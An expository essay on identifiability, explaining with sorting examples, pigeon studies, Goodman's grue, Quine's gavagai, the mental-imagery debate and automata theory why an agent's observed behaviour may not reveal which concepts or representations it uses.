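# When an agent's behaviour does not reveal which concepts it uses

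## Two agents that act alike for different reasons

In machine learning, economics and psychology, an agent is anything that takes in a situation and chooses an action, such as a pigeon, a shopper or a neural network. People who watch an agent usually want to know what it is responding to, because that determines what it will do when the situation changes. Its past actions are evidence of this, but sometimes they are not enough. Two agents can respond to different things yet act identically in every observed situation, then act differently in a new one. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have studied when this can happen, under the name of identifiability. Their results show limits on what testing can establish about an AI system.

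### Red and round

Suppose an agent picks or leaves objects, each of which is red or blue and round or square. Observers have seen it encounter only red round objects, which it always picks, and blue square objects, which it always leaves.

If the agent's rule depends only on colour and shape and always gives the same answer for the same kind of object, it is a list of four answers, one for each kind. There are therefore 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The observations fix two of the four answers, which leaves four rules that fit.

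| Pick the object if it is... | Red round (seen) | Blue square (seen) | Red square (unseen) | Blue round (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | pick | leave | pick | leave |
| round | pick | leave | leave | pick |
| red and round | pick | leave | leave | leave |
| red or round | pick | leave | pick | pick |

Showing the agent a red square narrows its possible rules to two. If it picks the square, its rule is either "red" or "red or round"; if it doesn't, its rule is either "round" or "red and round". Showing it a blue round object then identifies which of the two it uses.

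The number of rules that fit depends heavily on the assumption that only colour and shape matter. Suppose objects also come in two sizes, and every object so far was small. Six of the eight kinds of object are then unseen, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit. With ten two-valued properties and still only two kinds seen, 2¹⁰²² rules fit. Nobody checks that many rules one by one, so in any realistic case much of the narrowing comes from an assumption about which rules are plausible.

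In 1961, George Reynolds ran an experiment similar to the red and round one on two pigeons. Vila and Monroy (2015) describe the procedure in *La atención en el pichón después de 50 años*. Pecks at a white triangle on a red background sometimes earned food, and pecks at a white circle on green never did. After six sessions, Reynolds showed the birds each shape on black and each colour with no shape. One bird pecked mostly at the triangle and the other mostly at the red, and Reynolds gave no experimental reason for the difference.

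Reynolds's result rests on two birds, and the replications disagree with it. Farthing and Hearst found in 1970 that colour controlled pecking more than shape did. In 1976, Wilkie and Mason compared how fast birds later learned to discriminate with colour alone and with shape alone, and found that both had gained some control. So a bird that ignores the triangle in Reynolds's test may still have learned something about it.

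Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, taught six pigeons to sort patterns of five coloured dots into two categories. One "perfect" dot always matched the correct category. In each training pattern, three of the other four dots also matched it and one matched the wrong category. A bird could therefore sort every training pattern correctly by following either the perfect dot or the majority of the others. All six birds reached 90 percent correct. The experimenters then showed them patterns in which the perfect dot matched one category and most of the others matched the other. On average the birds followed the perfect dot 76 percent of the time, with large differences between birds. According to a model fitted to the test choices, one bird attended only to the perfect dot, while four others spread their attention over several dots.

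The same study shows that whether two agents appear to act alike depends on which behaviour the observer records. Its two fastest learners both met the 90 percent criterion in five days, so they would look much the same in a record of their choices. But the birds also had to peck at each pattern before choosing, and the experimenters logged where. Late in training, one of the two put about 90 percent of these pecks on the perfect dot, and the other about 30 percent. Their choices on the conflict patterns differed much less, with the two birds following the perfect dot 94 and 85 percent of the time.

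### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards. The state is the agent's current situation, described in enough detail that knowing what happened earlier would not improve a prediction of what comes next. In the sorting task, the state is the object in front of the agent. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every state. Each line of the table is therefore a policy.

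A reward function assigns numbers to states, actions or transitions between states, and researchers model the agent as maximising the total over time. The full description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its five parts: the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the reward function R, and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the agent's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

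In the sorting task, suppose each new object is either red and round or blue and square, with equal probability, whatever the agent does. Picking a red object gives a reward of 1, picking a blue one gives −1, leaving any object gives 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that picks the red round objects and leaves the blue square ones receives an average reward of 0.5 per step, so its expected total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Now suppose the reward depends on shape instead, with 1 for picking a round object and −1 for picking a square one. The agent's expected total is still 5, because the two reward functions differ only on objects that never appear.

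A representation is the internal description of a situation that an agent computes and acts on. Echchahed and Castro treat it as a function that turns observations into a list of numbers, which the policy takes as input instead of the raw image. A feature is one component of that list. One sorting agent might compute a number that is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and pick an object whenever its number is 1. Another might do the same with roundness. The two agents would act the same on the two familiar kinds of object, despite using different features.

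The observed data are the situations in which people have watched or trained the agent, and what it did in them. A situation is off-distribution if it is absent from the observed data or very improbable given that data, as red squares and blue round objects are here. Some definitions of an agent already cover such situations. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a map from every possible change in its environment to the policy it would then follow.

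### When more data cannot help

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, with stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. In the textbook definition, a parameter of a statistical model is identifiable when different values of the parameter always produce different probability distributions over the data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) extends the idea beyond parameters and parametric models. The wider definition is the useful one here because a rule or a goal need not be a model parameter.

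Observers can identify the agent's rule in the sorting task if they see it handle all four kinds of object, but not if they see only red round and blue square ones, however many they watch. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives a way of counting that shows why. It keeps only the hypotheses that predict the agent's action in every observed situation. Of the 16 possible rules, 8 pick the red round object, and 4 of those leave the blue square one. Seeing what the agent does with a red square object reduces the number to 2, and a blue round object reduces it to 1. More red round objects rule out nothing further, because the first already eliminated every rule that leaves them.

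Assigning probabilities to the four surviving rules does not help an observer choose between them. Each rule predicted every action perfectly, so the observer's relative confidence in them will be the same after a million familiar objects as it was at the start. An observer who initially favoured "red" because it is simple will still favour it by the same margin. That preference may be sensible, but the agent's actions gave no evidence for "red" over the other three rules.

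Scarce data are a different problem, which the observer can solve by collecting more of the same data. Suppose the agent is erratic, and under one hypothesis it picks red round objects 70 percent of the time, while under another it picks them 80 percent of the time. After ten observations, the standard error on the observed share is about 14 percentage points, which is more than the gap between the hypotheses. After a thousand, it is about 1.4 points, and the observer can tell which hypothesis is right with little doubt.

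To an observer, having too little data can look the same as having data that could never separate two concepts. If one object in a million is a red square, unlimited data will contain enough red squares to separate "red" from "round". But a person who watches 100,000 objects has about a 90 percent chance of seeing no red squares, and will then be as stuck as if none existed. Waiting would eventually help, but making a red square and presenting it would help at once, and would also work where red squares never occur naturally.

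Whether an observer can set up such a test varies by field. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that econometricians work mainly with records of people's past choices. Their defining difficulty is whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations. Reinforcement learning researchers usually own the simulator and can generate whatever situations they like, but they still have to think of one, like the red square, where the agents would act differently.

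Some authors call both problems "identifiability" and tell them apart with an adjective. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) uses "structural identifiability" for perfect, noise-free observations and "practical identifiability" for finite, noisy ones. The paper checks practical identifiability by restarting the fitting procedure from many random starting points to see whether it keeps reaching the same answer. That check could mislead for the sorting agent, because a procedure biased towards colour would return "red" on every restart even though three other rules fit just as well.

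Even when a parameter is identifiable, a limited sample may not give a precise estimate of it. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of choice models with an application to a language model, found that replacing some of the choices with an equal number that had known odds narrowed the confidence interval on one parameter by only about 0.8 percent. Doubling the number of choices with unknown odds cut the error in another parameter by 27 percent. Neither figure follows from an argument about what unlimited data would reveal. Most theorems about agents and their concepts are arguments of this kind, so their negative results hold at every sample size, but their positive results don't guarantee precise estimates from limited data.

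### "Identified up to"

Even when data can't identify a rule uniquely, they usually narrow the possibilities. The set of all hypotheses that fit the same unlimited data equally well is called an equivalence class. If we watch the agent with only red round and blue square objects, the 16 rules fall into four classes of four, according to what each rule does with those two kinds. We can tell which class the agent's rule is in, but not which member of the class it is. Statisticians say the rule is identified up to that equivalence. Adding red squares gives eight classes of two. With all four kinds, every class has a single member, which is how *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) characterises a fully identified model.

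How much an unresolved class matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the answer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) formalise this for reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and their condition also applies to rules. Let f be the data that a hypothesis would generate and g be what the observer needs to compute from the hypothesis. The ambiguity is harmless if any two hypotheses with the same f also have the same g. The four surviving rules meet this condition when g is the agent's action on the next blue square, because they all agree, but not when g is its action on a red square, where they split two against two.

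Some internal differences are harmless for every g that concerns behaviour. An agent that stores red as 0 and blue as 1, and picks objects stored as 0, would match an agent that stores red as 1 and picks on 1, for every possible object. The two differ only by a recoding, which is an invertible change of internal description with a matching change in how the agent reads it. An agent that picks round objects also fits the observed data, but it behaves differently from the other two at the first red square. If developers wanted "red" but trained a system that competently pursues "round", and discover this only at that point, the failure is usually called goal misgeneralisation.

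For any internal difference between agents, we can ask whether it leaves the observed data unchanged and, if it does, whether it can still change what an agent does later.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned precisely how each one affects blood pressure and the patient's outcome. The paper gives two internal models of the patients that agree on all these probabilities. In both, the first treatment succeeds for two patients in five and the second for three in five, so an AI using either model prescribes the second. The models differ on patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Under one model, the second treatment succeeds for four in five of these patients and the first for one in five. Under the other, the first succeeds for four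 in five and the second for two in five. The AI's earlier prescriptions and their results don't show which model it has, so they don't show which treatment it would prescribe for these patients.

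## What it means to use one concept rather than another

A doctor could find out which of the two models the medical AI has by giving it the case of one patient who takes the blood pressure drug. Some internal differences would never show up this way, however many cases the doctor tried, and others would show up only if someone tampered with the agent. All these kinds of difference can occur in the sorting task.

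### Recodings, concepts and mechanisms

Suppose an agent turns each object s into an internal description e(s), then uses a function g to turn that description into an action, so its policy is g(e(s)). A second agent applies an invertible function φ to the description, then undoes φ before applying g. Its action is g(φ⁻¹(φ(e(s)))), which equals g(e(s)) for every object, including objects nobody has seen. This is the general form of a recoding, and the simplest case is storing red as 0 instead of 1.

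If two concepts differ, as "red" and "round" do, some possible object would reveal the difference. But two agents can agree on every possible object and still work differently. Suppose one agent has a colour detector, which reads 1 for red objects, and a shape detector, which reads 1 for round objects. It picks an object whenever the colour detector reads 1. Another agent has the same shape detector, but in place of the colour detector it has a "mismatch" detector, which reads 1 for red squares and blue round objects. It picks an object when exactly one of its two detectors reads 1.

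| Object | Mismatch detector | Shape detector | Action | Action if the mismatch detector sticks at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red round | 0 | 1 | pick | pick |
| Red square | 1 | 0 | pick | leave |
| Blue round | 1 | 1 | leave | pick |
| Blue square | 0 | 0 | leave | leave |

Both agents pick every red object and leave every blue one, so testing them on any object would not distinguish them. But if the mismatch detector sticks at 0, the second agent starts picking round objects. A fault in the first agent's colour detector alone would not do this unless the fault itself depended on shape. The first agent picks everything if its colour detector sticks at 1, and nothing if it sticks at 0. This difference in mechanism matters to anyone who might damage, edit or retrain the agent.

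A recoding can also be a difference in mechanism. Mismatch and shape together carry the same information as colour and shape, so the second agent is a recoding of the first. It differs from the agent that stores red as 0 in how its parts correspond to the original's. In the agent that stores red as 0, sticking the colour detector at 0 has the same effect as sticking the original's at 1, so each fault in one part has a counterpart in the original. Sticking the mismatch detector at 0 makes colour copy shape, which no fault in a single part of the original does. A recoding therefore makes no difference to behaviour while the parts are left alone, but it may once someone changes them. Researchers have found neural networks that produce the same outputs but work differently inside, so this isn't limited to toy examples.

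### Grue

Nelson Goodman gave the best-known argument that past cases cannot settle which concept applies. His London lectures in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (Goodman 1953) took up David Hume's view that past regularities create habits in us, and that we predict the future from these habits. Goodman objected that only some regularities create such habits. For example, every word his audience had heard so far came before the final sentence of the lecture, but nobody expected every later word to come before it too.

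The main example uses an invented predicate. Pick some future time t. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. The argument then runs:

1. Every emerald that anyone has examined is green.
2. All those examinations took place before t, so every one of those emeralds is also grue.
3. If a past regularity were enough to support a prediction, the evidence would support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally.
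4. The two hypotheses conflict over emeralds that nobody examines until after t, since one predicts green and the other blue.
5. So a past regularity is not enough, and preferring "green" needs some further justification.

The mention of a time in the definition of "grue" is not enough to make it suspect, because whether a definition mentions a time depends on which predicates one starts with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would need to mention a time to define "green", as "grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen".

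Goodman's argument concerns a difference in concept, as with red and round. Some situation would distinguish the two concepts, but it may be much harder to arrange. An experimenter can make a red square today, but a test that requires examining something after t has to wait until t has passed. An agent whose rule is "red until Friday, round afterwards" would classify every red square it met on Thursday just as a "red" agent would.

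Goodman's own solution was that whether a prediction is valid depends on how people have used words to describe and predict the world. A hypothesis is "projectible" if it has at least one positive case, no negative cases and some cases still undecided, and if every conflicting hypothesis is overridden by a better-established one. This excludes the Friday rule, which no one has used to make predictions, but it doesn't help with the original sorting agent. "It picks whatever is red" and "it picks whatever is round" both fit the record, and both words are familiar, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. Goodman calls such hypotheses "non-projectible". Even where human usage favours one word, that is weak evidence about what a pigeon or a neural network responds to.

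### Gavagai

W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, asked what would remain open if an observer knew how a person would respond to every possible stimulus. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist working out an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist then says "Gavagai?" in different circumstances and notes whether the speaker agrees. Quine defined the sentence's "stimulus meaning" as the set of stimulations that would prompt agreement, paired with the set that would prompt disagreement. These sets include stimulations that never occur, so Quine's question, unlike the grue problem, does not depend on unseen cases.

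1. The linguist's evidence for a translation is the speaker's dispositions to respond.
2. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is a brief stage of a rabbit's life, and so are various undetached parts of a rabbit.
3. "Gavagai" would therefore have the same stimulus meaning whether it applied to rabbits, to rabbit stages or to undetached rabbit parts.
4. The linguist could try asking "Is this the same gavagai as that?", but would first have to translate the native word for "same". If "gavagai" means a rabbit stage, the supposed word for "same" could mean "belongs to the same animal as", and the speaker's answers would still fit.
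5. So the whole of a speaker's dispositions leaves open what the word refers to.

The encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908* emphasises the fourth step, because translating the words for "same" is part of the same guesswork as translating "gavagai". Quine also thought that linguists settle the matter by assuming that the speaker is like us. In the passage on rabbits, which *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reprints, a linguist who decides that "gavagai" refers to whole rabbits assumes that the speaker also has a short word for rabbits and none for their stages or parts.

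This argument concerns a recoding in which we change what "gavagai" refers to, and change "same" to match, without altering any response. Quine also argued that one could remap all the sentences of a speaker's language onto each other without changing any of the speaker's dispositions to speak, even though many sentences would be mapped to others that are not equivalent to them in any plausible sense.

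If we identify a concept by the situations in which it applies, "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" are the same concept, since a detector for either would switch on in exactly the same situations. "Red" and "round" are different concepts, since a red square would switch on a detector for red but not one for round. Quine's argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that a red square can distinguish them.

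Quine also noticed a converse problem. People who mean the same thing by a word can respond differently, so a difference in behaviour does not by itself prove a difference in concept. Suppose a local fly is usually found near rabbits. Speakers who know this might agree to "Gavagai?" on seeing the fly and a movement in the grass, while a linguist who has never heard of the fly would not yet say "rabbit". The difference may come from what they know about rabbits, and Quine saw no general way to separate such knowledge from the meaning of the word.

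### Pictures and propositions

Psychologists met a version of this problem in the 1970s, when they debated mental images. Some thought that people imagine objects in an internal format much like a picture. Others thought the format was a set of propositions, meaning abstract statements about an object's parts and how they relate. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone could not decide between the two views. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that operate on it, so a change in the processes can make up for a change in the representation.

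In Anderson's proof, a theory has an encoding process E that turns a stimulus S into an internal state, a process T that turns one internal state into another, and a process D that turns an internal state into a response. A rival theory has a different kind of internal state and its own encoding E\*. Suppose a one-to-one function f translates the original's states into the rival's, so that E\*(S) = f(E(S)) for every stimulus, and suppose that f and its inverse are both computable. Then give the rival these processes:

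T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x)))

D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x))

The rival recodes the original's state at every step of the process. When the original moves from state I to T(I), the rival moves from f(I) to f(T(I)). When the original responds, D\* translates the rival's state back and gives the same response.

Anderson showed that many representations can stand in for each other, but the proof does not cover all of them. It requires the rival to keep apart every pair of states that the original keeps apart, a condition Anderson called the preservation of internal distinctions. An agent that records only shape cannot mimic one that records colour and shape, because it puts round red and round blue objects in the same state and no f can separate them again.

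Anderson modelled, in two ways, an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard in which people saw letters at various angles and judged whether each was normal or mirror-reversed. People took longer the further the letter was from upright. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of 1s and 0s. The model turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional model, the letter is a list of statements about its line segments, their lengths, the angles between them and the letter's overall orientation. This model changes the orientation by a small amount at each step. Because only the orientation changes, the model doesn't have to convert the list into a grid and back, as the formula for T\* might suggest.

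Both models take more steps for larger rotations, so both predict longer response times. Anderson claimed that, in general, the rival can reproduce response times as well as responses because its steps match the original's one for one. To guarantee matching times, he had to assume that the rival could run f⁻¹, T and f together in the time the original takes to run T alone. He thought too little was known about the brain to rule that out.

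Anderson still saw a point in modelling, because a wrong prediction refutes a model and every model equivalent to it, and he thought no existing model accounted for all the results on imagery. But he held that without decisive physiological data, nobody could establish whether the internal format was pictorial or propositional. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann later used a similar trade-off in an argument about goals, where a change in how an agent plans makes up for a change in its reward function.

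### Response times and processing cost

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that Anderson's theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. One fallacy he listed was the belief that an invertible function connects the states of competing theories. He held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively, and that picture-like models appear to differ from propositional ones in this way. The shape-only agent shows why invertibility matters. If two theories of imagery discard different information, the invertible function f does not exist and the proof does not apply to them.

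Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979), who were building a picture-like computer model of imagery, accepted the proof but thought it uninteresting. In their view, it showed only that adding an operation and its inverse to any theory gives a clumsier theory with the same predictions. They took the letter example more seriously. A propositional model stores a letter's orientation separately from the relations between its parts, so it could compare the parts without rotating the letter, or rotate it in one jump. Anderson's model rotated it in small steps to fit the data, whereas a picture-like model stores shape and orientation in the same grid and so has to line up two grids to match them.

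They also proposed a test based on image size. Their model rotates an image by sweeping through a region of the grid and moving its points, so a larger image should take longer per step, and the extra time should grow with the angle. A model that rotates a letter by changing one number for its orientation should take no longer when the letter is larger. Early data from Kosslyn and colleagues pointed towards the predicted slowdown. Anderson could still match it by adding a delay that depends on size, but he would be choosing that delay to fit the result.

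The philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn also rejected Anderson's argument, although he favoured propositions over pictures. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, restated the objection using two theories that predict the same responses at the same times. One calculates the times from an equation, while the other derives them from the number of operations the system performs. Pylyshyn thought any psychologist would prefer the second, because it uses response time as evidence about the process rather than as one more output to match. He called theories "weakly equivalent" when they specify different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour, and argued that cognitive science aims for more than weak equivalence.

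Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* describes a stronger standard. Two procedures are strongly equivalent if they give the same outputs, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and corresponding states lead to corresponding states. Buller takes an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan, in which a computer receives the numbers 1 to 6 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. "Repeat the input" fits only the first five outputs. The formula (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4)(n−5) + n fits all six. So does a formula that ends in + 2n − n instead of + n, and the two formulas give the same output for every input. Flanagan would accept both as explanations. Buller objects that they are incompatible claims about how the computer reaches its answer.

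Anderson's mimics are an awkward case for this standard. Judged by the steps T and T\*, they have exactly the state-by-state correspondence that Buller requires, so they count as strongly equivalent. They differ only in how much work each step takes. Response times can therefore count as evidence against a rival only if we have independent reasons to think that certain operations are slow, because a theorist who could set the speed of each operation freely could fit any pattern of times.

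Response times also need interpreting. In "mental scanning" experiments, people memorise a map and then move their attention from one imagined landmark to another, and they take longer when the landmarks are farther apart. Pylyshyn explains this by saying that people know real scanning takes longer over longer distances and reproduce this when asked to imagine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes a study in which people took longer to scan a road labelled 80 miles than one labelled 20 miles, although both were the same length on the map. Kosslyn and colleagues replied that the labels show people can change their response times, not that they do so in the ordinary task. People who guessed that the experiment was about distance and time, or who admitted adjusting their times, showed the same relation between the two as everyone else.

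Preferring the simpler or more efficient process is also risky, because brains are not always efficient. Buller cites a 1966 experiment in which Saul Sternberg showed people up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been among them. People took longer to answer when the list was longer, but the digit's position made no difference. They seemed to search the whole list even after finding the digit. An observer who assumed the most efficient search would have picked the wrong process. Buller concludes that timing can decide between theories only if each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state, so psychologists have to study the two together.

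### Whether there is a fact to find

Pylyshyn and Flanagan disagree about more than method. Pylyshyn was a realist about the mind who held that beliefs, goals and representations have the same status in cognitive science as atoms and molecules have in physics. A claim about them can be true or false before anyone knows how to test it. But he did not think every accurate description of a system names something inside it. Planets follow laws of motion without containing representations of them. The visual system interprets images as if light usually came from above, and Pylyshyn thought this assumption was built into its structure, not represented in it. By the same reasoning, "it picks red things" is true of both the agent with a colour detector and the agent with a mismatch detector, but only the first has a part devoted to colour.

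According to Daniel Dennett, when a system is too complicated to explain by its physics or its design, we can treat it as having beliefs and goals and see whether this predicts what it does. He called this taking the "intentional stance". On this view, goals and beliefs are patterns that make behaviour predictable, and they need not match separate internal parts. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, interpret this to mean that several ascriptions of goals and beliefs can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

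Realists and followers of Dennett can agree on whether an agent uses the concept red or the concept round, because the two ascriptions predict different actions when a red square appears. They disagree about recodings. A realist can hold that an agent really uses one internal code and not another, while Dennett's approach gives no reason to prefer an ascription that doesn't improve any prediction. Differences in mechanism are an intermediate case, because knowing about them doesn't improve predictions about an intact agent but does help predict what a damaged one will do.

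Rajcic and Søgaard go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They mainly criticise a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which an agent is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its decisions well by assuming it is optimising for that goal. A mouse that heads steadily for cheese scores higher than one that wanders at random. Rajcic and Søgaard object that "cheese" is only one of many descriptions of the mouse's goal, which might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or an end to its hunger. More generally, they ask how to tell a goal with n conditions from the same goal with one more condition added.

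Many of these alternatives involve different concepts, and an experimenter can test them one at a time by swapping the cheese for another piece or feeding the mouse beforehand. The list of alternatives can always be extended, so no series of tests will rule out every refinement. This limits how precisely anyone can specify the mouse's goal, but it doesn't make "cheese" and "the left-hand corner" equally good descriptions of it.

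Rajcic and Søgaard's second argument is about computation. If two mice watch each other while looking for cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical obstacle to measuring goals in a realistic setting, but a weaker argument that there is nothing to measure. They themselves say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

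Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a network does not avoid the problem, because different internals can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as a sign that networks do not encode goals directly, though they allow that the classifiers may have been at fault. There is some reason to suspect the classifiers, because a network's weights fix its output for every input. If the two tasks call for different outputs, the information is in the weights, and running the network on examples from both tasks should reveal it.

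They also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the agent. A mouse looking for cheese may be aware only of looking for something yellow. An observer who calls its goal "cheese" is relying on the fact that yellow things in that maze are cheese. If the maze also contained a yellow sponge, the mouse might go to that too.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes the relation between a system and the model someone uses to study it, not a property of the system alone. They don't reject such scores, but want researchers to state the assumptions behind them. The result need not be a matter of taste, since two observers who have agreed on a candidate goal, a set of situations and a formula should get the same score from the same mouse. They use judgement earlier, when they choose which goals to compare and which situations to include.

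## State representations: which distinctions an agent's actions reveal

An observer who doesn't yet know an agent's goal can ask the more basic question of which situations the agent treats as different. An agent that stores only colour represents red squares and red round objects the same way, while one that also stores shape represents them differently. Similarly, the agent must learn from its observations which situations in the world differ in ways that matter. Some theorems apply to both problems, but solving one does not solve the other, because an agent can recover every state of the world without its actions revealing this to an observer.

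### Moore's machines

In 1956, Edward Moore asked how much someone could learn about a sealed machine by feeding it inputs and recording its outputs. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) defines such a machine as a finite set of states, a rule that gives the next state for every state and input, and an output for every state.

Suppose a machine looks at red and blue objects one at a time and has a lamp. It starts in state A.

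| State | Lamp | Next state after red | Next state after blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | B | A |
| B | off | C | A |
| C | on | D | A |
| D | on | D | A |

The lamp lights after two red objects in a row and stays on until a blue one appears. To find out which states an experimenter could tell apart, we can sort them into groups and keep splitting the groups until nothing changes:

1. The lamp is off in A and B and on in C and D, so the first groups are {A, B} and {C, D}.
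2. A red object takes A to B, where the lamp is off, and takes B to C, where it is on. So A and B belong in separate groups.
3. C and D both go to D after red and to A after blue, so no sequence of objects will ever separate them.

The machine records whether it has seen exactly two red objects in a row or more than two, but this never affects the lamp. Merging C and D gives a three-state machine with the same responses. Calude and colleagues proved that this kind of merging always produces the smallest machine with the same responses, and that any other such machine of that size is a copy with its states renamed. Kaloper and Rudnicki (1994), in *Minimization of Finite State Machines*, gave a computer-checked proof of a closely related theorem. An observer who knew how the lamp responds to every sequence would therefore know that the machine has at least three states and how they connect,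 but not that it has a fourth.

No finite experiment can establish even this without further assumptions. Moore proved that for any machine and any experiment, some other machine would produce the same results in that experiment but different results in another. For example, a lamp with a built-in counter could match this one for a million objects and then never light again, much as the rule "red until Friday, round afterwards" matches the rule "red" until Friday.

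A limit on the number of states solves this problem. Suppose the observer knows that the machine has at most four states and can restart it at will. Two candidate machines have at most eight states between them. Sorting these states by output gives at least two groups. Each further input that reveals anything new must split a group, and eight states that start in two groups can be split at most six times. Any difference between the candidates therefore appears within six inputs, so the machine's responses to all 64 sequences of six objects determine its response to every longer sequence.

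Restarting matters because an experiment can destroy the evidence it was meant to collect. If an experimenter finds the lamp off and shows the machine a blue object, the machine moves to A whether it was in A or B. *Automata* describes a machine of Moore's in which any two states can be told apart by some experiment, but no single experiment works for every pair, because each possible first input makes one pair indistinguishable. An observer with only one copy of that machine may never learn which state it started in.

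### When the hidden state is a list of numbers

Engineers often model systems whose internal state is a list of numbers x. In the linear case, an input u updates the list, and the output y is a weighted sum of its components:

xₜ₊₁ = Fxₜ + Guₜ

yₜ = Hxₜ

A system of this kind is a minimal realisation of its input-output behaviour if no system with a shorter list behaves the same way. Rudolf Kalman showed in the 1960s that minimal realisations of the same behaviour differ only by an invertible matrix T. If one stores x, any other stores Tx, and its matrices are TFT⁻¹, TG and HT⁻¹. Each T cancels a T⁻¹ between input and output, as in Anderson's argument about mental images.

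This leaves more open than a renaming of states does, because T can mix the components. Suppose a system stores two numbers, starting from zero. At each step one keeps 90 percent of its value, the other keeps 50 percent, and both add the latest input. The output is their sum. A second system stores the sum p and the difference q of those two numbers, and updates them like this:

pₜ₊₁ = 0.7pₜ + 0.2qₜ + 2uₜ

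qₜ₊₁ = 0.2pₜ + 0.7qₜ

If the second system outputs p, the two will agree on every sequence of inputs. An observer can work out that the state needs two numbers, and that the effects of past inputs fade at rates of 0.9 and 0.5, but can't tell whether either component stands for the slow-fading part alone. Recovering the individual components takes further assumptions or interventions, which researchers have studied mostly as ways to recover the hidden causes of observations.

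### What a policy requires an agent to distinguish

Reinforcement learning researchers describe the same kind of merging with a state abstraction, which *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as a function φ from world states to abstract states. If φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), an agent that sees only the abstract state cannot tell s₁ from s₂. In the thesis's example, an agent walks down a wide, empty hallway to an exit at the far end. The agent can still act optimally if the abstraction keeps the distance along the hall but drops the position across it.

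How much an abstraction can safely drop depends on what it must preserve. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman ordered five types of abstraction. Their definitions use Q\*(s, a), the expected discounted total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally. Qᵖ(s, a) is the corresponding value if the agent takes the same action and then follows some policy p.

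| What the abstraction preserves | Two states may share an abstract state only if... |
|---|---|
| The model | every action gives the same reward and the same probability of reaching each abstract state |
| All action values | Qᵖ is the same for every action and every policy p |
| Optimal action values | Q\* is the same for every action |
| The best action and its value | the best action is the same and has the same value |
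| The best action | the best action is the same |

Each condition implies the ones below it, so an abstraction that preserves the model also preserves everything else in the table.

Suppose that picking a red round object gives a reward of 1, a red square 3, a blue round object −1 and a blue square −5. Leaving an object gives no reward, and the next object is random whatever the agent does. The best policy is to pick red objects and leave blue ones. An abstraction that preserves only the best action can use two abstract states, one for each colour. An abstraction that also preserves the value of the best action needs three, because the two red objects give different rewards. Preserving Q\* takes four, because picking a blue square would be worse than picking a blue round object, even though the agent should do neither.

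Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* gives a grid-world example with four variables, the coordinates X and Y, a colour and a counter. Preserving Q\* requires X, Y and the colour, preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X. The colour affects only the cost of an action that is never worth taking, so it changes Q\* but not the best action or its value.

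An observer who watches the optimal agent in either example sees only its best actions, which are compatible with every abstraction in the table. An agent with policy g(e(s)) must act the same way in any two situations that have the same internal description e(s). So if its actions or action probabilities differ between two situations, its representation must separate them. But the representation may also separate situations in which the agent acts the same way, because we can add any fact about the situation to e(s) and let g ignore it. A policy therefore reveals only the minimum set of distinctions in the agent's representation. To set a maximum, the observer needs other information, such as a limit on the agent's memory. For example, an agent that can store only one bit about each object cannot store both its colour and its shape.

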